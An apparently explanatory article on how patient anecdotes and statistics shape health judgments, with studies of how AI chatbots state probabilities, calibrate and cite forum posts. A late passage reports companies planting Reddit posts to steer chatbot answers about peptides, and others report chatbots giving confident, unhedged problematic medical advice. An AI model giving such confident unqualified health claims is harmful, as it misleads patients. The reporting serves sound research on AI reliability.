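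When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, 41% of people chose bypass after reading stories that matched the statistics, but only 20% did after reading stories that didn't. A person may sensibly prefer the easier procedure, but the cure rates were identical in both versions, so the mix of stories should not have halved the share who chose surgery. When people saw the cure rates in an icon array and took a short quiz on them, 38% chose bypass after the matching stories and 44% after the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

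A second study by the same team tested the picture and the quiz separately. The quiz made no difference, but the picture raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%. Fagerlin and colleagues concluded that the picture had weakened the influence of the anecdotes. It could equally mean that the picture made bypass more attractive to everyone, whatever stories they had read. Line and colleagues found that effect with their array, so this second result doesn't conflict with theirs.

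In the first study, the picture and quiz did make a difference. Mismatched stories cut the share choosing bypass by 21 points when the statistics were in prose, but raised it by 6 points when readers had the picture and quiz. That swing is too large to put down to chance. One likely reason the studies disagree is that their stories misled people in different ways. The mismatched angina stories made both treatments seem to work half the time, and a picture with 75 coloured figures next to one with 50 corrects that mistake. Jamie's story didn't give a false count. Readers could see that she was one green figure among many blue ones, and still disliked the treatment more.

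The tasks differed too. The angina patients chose between two treatments, each presented with a story of failure, so any dislike the stories caused would partly cancel out, whereas the B-12 injections had no competing treatment. The circle around Jamie may also have made the array less effective by drawing people's eyes to a failure. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

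Ubel suggests that the picture may change how a risk feels. It probably didn't work by teaching people the cure rates, because he reports that people did equally well on questions about the statistics whether or not they had seen it, and that it helped people who were good with numbers at least as much as others. If he is right, the people who read the cure rates in prose knew them but still based their decisions on the stories.

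### Why the pooled studies disagree

Many experiments have tested whether stories or statistics are more persuasive, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results into overall estimates. An early one, Allen and Preiss's *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (1997), found statistics slightly more persuasive. The results of later meta-analyses are more complicated.

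Whether a story outweighs statistics depends partly on what the experimenter measures. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014) looked separately at beliefs, attitudes and intentions. For cancer screening, a belief might be that it finds tumours early, an attitude that it is a good thing, and an intention to book an appointment. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions. The figures in a health campaign could therefore convince people without getting them to act.

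Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the threat was severe, the issue was about health or the outcome would affect the person making the judgment. Statistics were more persuasive under the opposite conditions. The average result of any meta-analysis therefore depends on which studies it includes. It would favour statistics if most of the studies tested beliefs about minor matters, and stories if most tested what frightened patients intend to do.

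People can use worse evidence when more is at stake. A standard theory of persuasion predicts the reverse, because people who care about a decision think harder about it and should notice which evidence is better. Freling, Saini and Yang argue in *Involved but Inaccurate* that this prediction holds only as long as people don't feel personally at risk. In their first study, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy and a colleague's experience favoured the other. Making the decision matter more could reduce people's reliance on the colleague's experience, but making them feel vulnerable increased it. Someone with a worrying diagnosis is likely to feel both involved and vulnerable.

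The experiments by Line and colleagues only partly fit this picture. In the fourth, on pregnancy, birth control and HPV, bad stories lowered women's ratings and hardly changed men's. This would make sense if personal relevance matters, but the difference between the sexes was too uncertain to rely on. Jamie's story, however, had a large effect on judged effectiveness, which is a belief, and statistics are supposed to influence beliefs more than stories do. The results probably differ because the meta-analyses compare messages based on statistics with messages based on stories, whereas Line and colleagues added a story to statistics that people already had. A person may find a trial more convincing than an anecdote and still lower her estimate of a treatment's effectiveness after reading both.

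Another meta-analysis, Oschatz and Marker's *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (2020), pooled 14 studies and found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, with no difference for beliefs. The other messages were anything that wasn't a story, such as a brochure giving reasons for screening, and they didn't have to contain statistics. Some of the stories were also in audio or video form. The result therefore doesn't show that stories persuade better than good statistics, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding on attitudes.

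Vividness alone may not explain the power of stories. A mother too tired to read to her daughter is easier to picture than 12.7%, but when Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982, they found little sign that vivid information is generally more persuasive than dull information. Case histories did often have more influence than statistics, but they differ from statistics in other ways too. A case history is about a person, has a sequence of events and usually suggests a cause. Musolff and colleagues also found that irrelevant stories about a company had an extra effect only when they made it sound good or bad, not when they just described it in detail.

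### What people remember a day later

Most of these experiments asked for a judgment within minutes, but a patient may decide about a drug days after reading about it, having forgotten some of the information. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested 985 people twice, one day apart. Participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product, they got a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a single review with a story attached, such as one in which a rude waiter served Justin stale fish. For a third, they got no information.

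At first, the statistic moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points on average, compared with 18.3 for the story. Both shifts were close to what Bayes' rule gives when the story is counted as just one review. A day later, people had forgotten more of the statistic than of the story, and the statistic's effect had fallen to 5.6 points while the story's had fallen only to 12.3.

When asked what they remembered, 61% correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative. Only 27% could do the same for the statistic, and 7% remembered its numbers. Emotion can explain only a little of this gap, since people still recalled 49% of the stories with neutral content. Graeber and colleagues attribute most of it to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. A story about Justin and his sushi resembles fewer other memories than a set of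 review counts does. Consistent with this explanation, the gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six.

Some participants had to imagine a typical review while they read the statistic. This didn't affect their first guess, but the statistic influenced them more the next day, even though they had made up the review's details.

These were product reviews, so the exact rates of forgetting may not carry over to medicine. But the result points to a problem that a five-minute experiment would miss. The man with the statin might read the trial figures and the stranger's post in the same evening and weigh them sensibly. By the weekend he may have forgotten the figures but still remember the stranger's trouble with the stairs.

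### How much weight does one case deserve?

Jamie's story deserved no weight as evidence about the injections, because she was already among the 1,000 patients. If she had been a new patient from outside the trial, the injections would have worked for 873 of 1,001 people, and the success rate would have fallen from 87.3% to 87.2%. It would take 92 new failures, with no new successes, to bring the rate below 80%.

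A new case counts for more when there are fewer earlier ones. If 9 of 10 patients in a tiny trial got better, one further failure would lower the success rate from 90% to 82%. In general,

fall in the success rate = old success rate ÷ (number of earlier cases + 1)

For someone with a very rare disease, three or four accounts from other patients may be much of the available evidence. The formula assumes that the new patient is like the earlier ones and that her story reached the reader by chance. It also applies only to the outcome the researchers counted.

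A story may be about an outcome the statistics don't cover. If Jamie had gone deaf after her injection and nobody in the trial had tested the patients' hearing, pointing out that 873 people's headaches improved would not address her deafness. Something similar happened with the Covid vaccines. Line and colleagues mention that in the months after vaccination began, more and more people reported changes in their menstrual cycles, and that research later confirmed the effect. The vaccines' good results in large trials were no reason to dismiss those reports, because the results were about a different question.

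The early reports couldn't show whether vaccination affected menstrual cycles either, because some women would have had an unusual month anyway, just as some people on statins would have had sore muscles without the drug. But the reports could give researchers a reason to compare cycles before and after vaccination, or between vaccinated and unvaccinated women.

A story can also lead someone to discover that the overall figure comes from the wrong group. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients in the B-12 trial were under 65 and that the injections worked for 810 of them, or 90%. The other 100 were older, and the injections worked for 63 of them, so the total is still 873. A woman of 70 who hears that the injections failed for her 72-year-old neighbour learns almost nothing from that one failure. But if it prompts her to ask how older patients did, she will find that her own chance is nearer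 63% than 87%. Gigerenzer faced the same problem of choosing the right group with his HIV test.

Some decisions depend on what an outcome is like as well as how likely it is. Two women may agree that 5% of patients have severe pain after a procedure and reasonably make different choices because one of them has heard a patient describe the pain. A story can rightly change how much someone minds a risk, but it misleads her if it also makes her think the risk is higher than 5%.

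### Who posts a story?

So far each story has come from a researcher, who knew how many other patients there were. Online, people decide for themselves whether to write about their treatment, and those who do may differ greatly from those who don't. Suppose a treatment helps 300 of the 1,000 people who use it. If 10% of the people it helps post about it, but only 1% of the other 700 do, there will be 30 favourable posts and 7 unfavourable ones. Then 81% of the posts will praise a treatment that doesn't help most of the people who use it.

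Every post in this example is true. Reading more of them wouldn't help either, because 10,000 users would produce 370 posts and 81% of those would still be favourable. The true odds of being helped are 3 to 7, but satisfied users are ten times as likely to post, so the odds among the posts are 30 to 7. To get back to the true odds, a reader would have to divide by ten, and hardly anyone reading a forum knows how much more often satisfied users post.

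The bias can also run the other way. If 1% of the patients whom the B-12 injections helped posted about them, and 10% of the rest did, there would be about 9 favourable posts and 13 unfavourable ones. Most posts would then be unfavourable, even though the treatment works for seven people in eight. Line and colleagues expect bad news to have the advantage online, and they cite a review of the most-watched YouTube videos about vaccines, which found that 65% discouraged vaccination.

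Selection continues after someone tells a story, because other people choose whether to repeat it. Sanders Thompson (2013), in *Making decisions in a complex information environment*, notes that people are more willing to pass on stories that arouse emotion. She adds that family stories tend to show one side of a treatment. A relative it harmed may not be able to say how it might have helped, and one it helped may know nothing about its side effects.

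### Anecdotes and base-rate neglect

Being swayed by Jamie's story looks much like base-rate neglect. In both cases, a person has a figure for a whole group but gives it too little weight because of information about an individual. Freling, Saini and Yang treat base-rate neglect as another example of people being insensitive to statistics when they also have more vivid information. Bar-Hillel's idea that people rely on whatever seems most relevant could also apply to both, since a patient's experience may feel closer to one's own situation than a percentage does.

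A positive mammogram is evidence about the woman who had it, but she may struggle to combine it with the base rate. Jamie's story is about somebody else, so readers who already have the trial result should not change their estimate of the treatment's effectiveness. The people who read about Jamie had a simple success rate that needed no calculation. Teaching people Bayes' rule, or giving them counts instead of percentages, may therefore help less with anecdotes than with test results.

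In the forum example, someone who has only the 37 posts can't neglect the base rate in the strict sense, because she has never seen it. If she concludes that the treatment helps 81% of users, she has the right figure for the people who posted but is mistakenly using it as the base rate for all 1,000 people who took the treatment, 963 of whom didn't post.

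## Do AI health answers state probabilities?

A chatbot user is no better off than the forum reader if the chatbot's answers leave out the base rate. Most of the chatbots that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 gave few figures unless the user asked for them in some detail, although one gave a number more often than not. Nobody has yet published the most direct test, which would count how many answers to a large sample of real health questions include the chance of the outcome. The existing studies measured narrower things, so their results depend heavily on exactly what the researchers asked.

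### What does "rare" mean?

Drug leaflets often describe a side effect as "rare" or "common", and a patient may well ask a chatbot what the word means. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) simulated such questions about ten verbal probability terms. Between 10 and 13 March 2025, they sent 800 questions to each of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied how serious the medical condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted the replies that contained no number.

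ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. For example, if a chatbot left the number out of 50% of its replies to calm patients (odds of 1 to 1), anxious wording would raise that share to 82% (odds of 4.63 to 1).

Replies to anxious patients tended to contain fewer numbers, though they were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Jackson and colleagues point out that patients in earlier research wanted numbers, although some people may prefer replies like these.

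These percentages cover only answers to simulated patients who asked what a word meant, which varies with the context. A question about statins and muscle pain could be answered from trials, so a chatbot might be more likely to give a figure. Still, the simulated patients were asking about the size of a risk, and three of the four chatbots usually answered without a number. They could give one when instructed to. In a second experiment, the researchers required a single probability and compared the answers with two other sets of readings.

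One set came from members of the public, whose interpretations the team had pooled in an earlier review. The other came from the European Commission's guidance for drug labels, which fixes a range for each word. According to Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, a "very rare" side effect should affect no more than 1 person in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for "rare", 1 in 100 for "uncommon" and 1 in 10 for "common", and anything above that is "very common".

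| Term | European labels | Public's average reading | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% and 80.0% |

If a European leaflet calls a side effect rare, at most 10 in every 10,000 people who take the drug should get it. A patient who asked these chatbots what "rare" means would be given, on average, an answer equivalent to 420 in 10,000. Patients also overestimate when they interpret such words themselves. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 120 statin users interpreted "common" as 34% on average.

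Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to the public than to the guidance. For "common", this is true of ChatGPT-4o (38.5%) and Gemini (65.5%), but Claude's 16.5% was much nearer to the European limit of 10% than to the public's 58.7%. The disagreement between models may matter more to a patient, since one app could give a number four times as high as another for the same word on the same leaflet. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the number also changed significantly with the severity of the condition or the patient's anxiety, although neither affects what a label means by "common".

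### Questions about cancer screening

Cancer screening is a harder test because good figures exist and people need them to decide whether to be screened. For *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) wrote 36 questions about mammograms and the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. In June and July 2024, they put each question 20 times to each of three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large (the model behind the French chatbot Le Chat). They repeated the questions because a model can answer differently each time, and collected 2,160 answers.

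The team scored the answers with two tools. MAPPinfo is an established checklist for written patient information, and includes items such as who wrote it and whether it has suitable graphics. The team based ebmNucleus on a German guideline and limited it mostly to what a person needs for a decision. Both tools require numbers for benefits and harms. MAPPinfo also covers how common the disease is, and ebmNucleus covers whether a probability comes with its reference group, so that readers know which group "a 10% chance" refers to. Patient stories count against an answer. An answer could get all three ebmNucleus points for explaining a positive test only if it gave the positive predictive value, which was 7.5% for the woman of 52.

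The questions came in three versions that assumed different amounts of knowledge. About a positive test result, the least informed version asked what it meant, the next asked for the positive predictive value, and the most informed supplied numbers to reason with. All three models scored higher on better-informed questions. Once differences between the models are set aside, the version of the question accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores on ebmNucleus, compared with about a fifth on MAPPinfo. Even on the best-informed questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored below half of the maximum, and Le Chat did only somewhat better.

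This is unfortunate for the people who most need a base rate. A woman who knows to ask for the positive predictive value already understands that a positive mammogram is not a diagnosis, while one who doesn't understand this will probably ask what the result means and so get a worse answer.

To see what ordinary people would ask, the team recruited 300 adults in October 2024 who roughly matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each used one of the same three models and could ask up to four questions about breast or prostate cancer screening. The typical question was seven words long. When people had no help with their questions, the answers earned about 17% of the maximum score on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus.

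The scoring tools also give marks for things like references and the quality of the evidence, so the 13% figure is not the share of answers that contained a probability. The task lowered the scores too. Participants had to find out about screening in general, so someone might type "Tell me about breast cancer screening" and get an overview of several methods instead of figures for mammograms. Rebitschek and colleagues estimate that this affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus. But the average answer earned only about 3.5 points, less than half of the 9 unaffected points even if all of them came from there, so the task can't explain the whole shortfall.

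The other participants first saw a short hint that told them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were to happen. The hint raised the scores on both tools modestly, accounting for 4% to 5% of the variation, but the answers still fell well short of the standard. People who saw it wrote questions averaging 8.2 words instead of 7.3. A company could easily show such a hint next to the box where users type, or include it in the instructions the model receives with every question. Rebitschek and colleagues mention both, but worry that the automatic version might leave users less involved in their own decisions.

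Without the hint, people with more education and more chatbot experience got better answers on ebmNucleus. People who often used chatbots for health information got worse ones, after allowing for education and general experience. Regular use may weaken the habit of asking how common things are, but it could equally be that people who care little about numbers turn to chatbots more often. A survey taken on a single occasion can't distinguish between these explanations.

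The marks also involved a good deal of judgement. Pairs of raters often disagreed in the first experiment, and a third person settled the differences. All three models are more than two years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a chatbot would score today.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

A chatbot that doesn't give a probability as a number has to describe it in words, which may not match the probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested this on seven models that anyone can download (DeepSeek R1-7B, Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B, Olmo 3-7B, Gemma 3-4B and two sizes of Qwen3) and two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and the much stronger GPT-5.4.

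The language models had to describe the output of an imaginary prediction program. In one scenario, the program estimated a patient's chance of having cancer. The model received 100 estimates scattered around a value between 5% and 95% that the researchers had chosen. It picked one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe the chance. It also picked a phrase for how certain the prediction was, which depended on how tightly the estimates clustered. Other scenarios involved floods, severe drug allergies, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights.

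The researchers asked every question ten times to measure consistency, which is the share of pairs of replies that match:

consistency = matching pairs ÷ all pairs

Ten replies make 45 pairs. If nine replies are "unlikely" and one is "likely", 36 of the pairs match, so the model's consistency is 36 ÷ 45, or 0.8.

Their calibration score measures something different from the calibration of stated probabilities, where claims made at 70% should be right 70% of the time. It checks whether a model uses its phrases in the right order. Suppose a model calls probabilities of 15% and 35% "unlikely" and probabilities of 25% and 85% "likely". There are four ways to pair an "unlikely" case with a "likely" one:

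| "Unlikely" case | "Likely" case | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | Yes |
| 15% | 85% | Yes |
| 35% | 25% | No |
| 35% | 85% | Yes |

Three of the four are in the right order, so the model scores 0.75. The researchers then lowered the score if the model never used some of the seven phrases.

GPT-5.4 always gave the same reply to the same question (a consistency of 1.0) and scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood. The two Qwen models came next with 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest did worse. A model could order its phrases perfectly and still call a 10% risk "likely", so the team also compared the phrases with the probabilities that experts attach to them. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while seven other models were off by 24 to 41. All nine tended to choose phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

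The models did much worse at describing how certain a prediction was. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 got 0.37. Most of the time they chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them the exact figures instead of a list of estimates didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

The certainty score may be a little harsh. Even in the least certain cases, the estimates for a 45% risk would mostly have fallen between about 30% and 60%. Few people would call that range "completely uncertain", yet a model lost marks if it never used the phrase. When the researchers measured the spread of the estimates differently, GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57, still far below its 0.96 for likelihood.

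When GPT-5.4 has the right figure for the probability of an outcome, it will usually choose a suitable phrase. But the researchers supplied the figure in the experiment, while a chatbot answering a patient often has to find or remember one, and it may be wrong. They also tested no probability below 5%. Statins cause muscle damage in about 1 person in 10,000 a year, and we can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-5.4 would describe that differently from a risk of 1 in 100. Seven phrases are also too few to distinguish even ten probabilities, so a patient who gets only the phrase gets less information than the model had.

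### Confident answers and newer models

An answer can sound very confident without giving figures. In February 2025, a team led by Nicholas Tiller asked five publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. In their audit, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, the researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

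The chatbots answered confidently throughout, with few caveats, and declined only two of the 250 questions. If answers sound equally certain whether or not they have serious problems, a reader can't use their tone to decide which to trust. The references weren't much help either, because no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

The figure of one in two is probably too high for everyday questions. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, says the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice and accept that this may have exaggerated the problem. One question, quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes it has some. Real patients only sometimes ask questions with false assumptions. Of the 49 highly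 problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, and only 9 from closed questions with set answers.

The audit also checked whether answers lacked context, for example by giving scientific and unscientific claims equal standing. Leaving out a base rate is a different fault. A chatbot could firmly and correctly advise against raw milk without saying how often it makes people ill.

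Newer models have been more accurate. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccine myths in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, even when the person asking claimed to believe them. In late May 2026, researchers collected 110 answers about blood vessel disease and surgery from five public chatbots for *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*. They gave 107 of the answers the top mark for agreement with medical guidelines, but warned that a test nearly every answer passes can't establish that the answers are safe to act on.

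Results still vary between products. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, four from Gemini and four from Copilot, contained a false or misleading statement. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* reports an average accuracy score of 2.63 out of 3 for GPT-5.5 and 1.49 for Gemini. Gemini scored lower largely because it left out important information.

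An answer can score high for accuracy without including probabilities. The reply telling the man with the statin that some people get muscle pain agrees with the guidelines and could earn full marks. The newest models may well give more numbers than the chatbots of early 2025 did, but as of December 2026, no published study shows how often they include a base rate in their health answers. The most recent model in the studies of probability language, GPT-5.4, chose phrases from a list rather than answering a patient.

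### Other patients' stories in AI answers

Some AI products build their answers from strangers' posts like the one the man with the statin read. Reddit Answers, a search tool on the discussion site Reddit, combines relevant posts and comments into a single answer that quotes users and links to what they wrote. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions based on real posts, three times each. The posts came from 20 communities, including ones about health anxiety, women's health, questions for doctors, money, law and relationships.

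The stories lose much of their personal character when the tool summarizes them. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments that the tool quoted but only 0.06% of its answers. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a summary can't use "I" for someone else's experience. But "my legs were so sore that I threw the tablets away" may become "leg pain can lead people to stop treatment", which sounds like a general finding. A reader could then mistake one person's experience for something researchers had measured. Goyal and colleagues studied the answers, not their readers, so we don't know how often readers make this mistake.

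The tool also tends to choose comments that other users scored highly. Half of those it used had a higher score than about 91% of the comments in the same discussion. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the total but only 0.5% of those it used. It was more likely to pick formal writing and less likely to pick accounts of personal experience. The voting and the tool's selection may therefore add to the bias that comes from who chooses to post.

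The tool can also draw on different people's posts when a question is repeated. When Goyal and colleagues asked the same questions again about five hours later, it used exactly the same posts only 42% of the time for questions from the larger communities and 25% for those from the smaller ones. Two patients with the same worry could read about quite different experiences on the same day.

404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that in October 2025 a moderator noticed Reddit's app showing AI answers beside a discussion among family doctors. One answer suggested kratom, a herbal extract with serious risks, for pain. When the moderator asked about medical uses of heroin, one answer warned about addiction, but another linked to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life, according to the moderator's account on Slashdot. Even if that was true, posts like this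 leave out the people who died of an overdose. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reported that Reddit later said it had changed how the feature handles sensitive topics.

Google tried something similar in March 2025, when it launched "What People Suggest", which used AI to sort online discussions of a health condition into themes. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* gives the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the disease exercise. A year later, Google had dropped the feature, according to a Guardian report summarised in KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* reports that Google said it was simplifying its results page and had not dropped the feature because of safety or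 quality.

In May 2026, Budaraju announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google's AI answers would include quotations from online discussions and social media. In Google's own screenshots, some of these quotations appear under the heading "Expert Advice", as MacRumors noted in *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026). Budaraju's example is about photographing the northern lights, and she doesn't mention health. If the heading appeared above a patient's story, it would make an anecdote look like a professional opinion.

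General chatbots seldom cite stories like these. Goyal and colleagues gave the same 1,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available, and only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit. The models linked far more often to sources such as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. But models also learn from forum posts during training, so citations don't show everything that shapes an answer.

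In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone therapy. They said companies were manipulating discussions there to change chatbots' answers about these products, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Some of the patient accounts that models learn from may therefore be advertising.

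## Do AI models use base rates and know when they may be wrong?

Having chatbots always state a probability would help only if the probabilities were about right. Models do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule well when given the numbers, but they are less reliable when they have to supply the base rate themselves. Their confidence in their answers matches their accuracy on some kinds of question and is far too high on others.

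### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

In 2018 and 2019, 553 clinicians, most of them doctors, took part in a national survey about five short cases. They estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same cases to GPT-4, 100 times each, and compared both sets of answers with ranges from published research. A year later Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the exercise with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. These are the median estimates for two of the cases:

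| Case | Range from research | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25% to 42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Pneumonia, positive test | 46% to 65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia, negative test | 10% to 19% | 50% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2% to 0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer, positive test | 3% to 9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
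| Breast cancer, negative test | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The clinicians and both models gave far too high a probability of pneumonia before the test. According to the research figures, a positive test multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. GPT-4 raised its estimate from 72% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by about 7, so it also gave the test too much weight. But with the right multiplier, its estimate would still have risen to 87%, so most of the error came from its starting estimate.

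GPT-4 estimated the chance of breast cancer after a positive test at 7.8%, which is inside the research range, but it got there through two errors that cancelled out. Its estimate before the test was about five times too high, and it then multiplied the odds by only 6, when the research figures imply at least 10. GPT-4 may also have reproduced the 7.8% from a well-known textbook version of the mammogram problem, which has the same answer. The later model's estimate was right before the test and just below the research range after it.

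The newer model, o1-preview, wasn't always more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-4. One case described a patient as having a possible urinary tract infection when the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine. After a positive test, the chance of an infection was at most 8%, but both models estimated 90% and the clinicians estimated 80%. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 took the label in the question at face value, unlike some of the clinicians. On a heart case, o1-preview did much better. It estimated 11% after a positive test, while GPT-4 had estimated 69%. The range from research was 2% to 11%.

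GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results, but this comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Estimates from several hundred clinicians vary far more than those from 100 runs of one model, and the most extreme ones raise the clinicians' average error. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before the test (26%) was further from the truth than the clinicians' (20%), yet its average error was lower.

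In these four cases, the clinicians and the models had to supply the base rate themselves, so none of this is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. The fifth case was a plain statistical problem that gave the base rate, and the correct answer was 2%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%, the same mistake that Casscells and colleagues found at Harvard in 1978. GPT-4 answered 2% almost every time. Such problems are common in textbooks, so this one may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the model clearly didn't ignore the base rate it was given.

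### Where a model's base rates come from

A language model's information about how common a disease is comes from text, and how often people write about a disease is a poor guide to how many people have it.

In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well text frequency alone could identify the most likely diagnosis in 719 exam questions. Their program counts how often each candidate disease appears in a huge collection of text, and how often it appears near the patient's symptoms, such as double vision and a drooping eyelid. It then combines the counts using Bayes' rule, with each disease's total mentions standing in for its prevalence. The program answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text, and 20% expected from guessing.

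The language model and the counting method were both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. They mostly got different questions right, so the model must have been doing more than counting. OLMo is also tiny by current standards.

A stronger model may have the same problem. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, diagnosing simulated patients by itself, did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, and attributes this to medical text covering common diseases more. Bayes' rule requires some lean towards common diseases, but the lean should depend on how many patients have each disease, not on how much is written about it. Accuracy on rare diseases alone can't show which of the two the model is following.

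### Why the next word's probability isn't a disease's probability

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then picks one. Someone could ask the model whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and read off the probability that the next token is "yes".

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, on the records of 660 hospital patients. Doctors had established that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results into a paragraph and asked the models whether the patient had each condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They then rescaled the models'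 probabilities for the two letters to add up to 100%.

The probability of "yes" was always between 32.3% and 33.7%, whether nearly half of the patients had the condition or only a ninth did. In a random pair of patients, one with a condition and one without it, the probability would be higher for the patient with the condition about half the time, which is no better than chance.

The reason is that a token's probability measures how likely the text is, which depends on how similar passages usually continue, how the question is worded and even whether "A" is a more common reply than "B". A model can therefore give a condition a 33% probability without 33 in 100 such patients having it. Asking the models to state a percentage in words worked no better. An ordinary statistical program trained on the same patients' records did better than either method, which is unsurprising because it had learned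 how common each condition was.

Both models are old and small, so the near-constant 33% shouldn't count against current models. But the distinction between the two probabilities applies to models of any size.

### Telling a model what is common

If a model's own base rates are doubtful, researchers can tell it what is common and see whether its answers change. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists and asked for its three most likely diagnoses. With no context, the right answer was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases come up often, and fell to 59.9% when they told the model it was a family doctor seeing a patient in a clinic.

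One woman with a contraceptive device had a rare bacterial infection called actinomycosis. Claude first suggested ordinary pelvic inflammatory disease, but named actinomycosis after it was told about the quiz.

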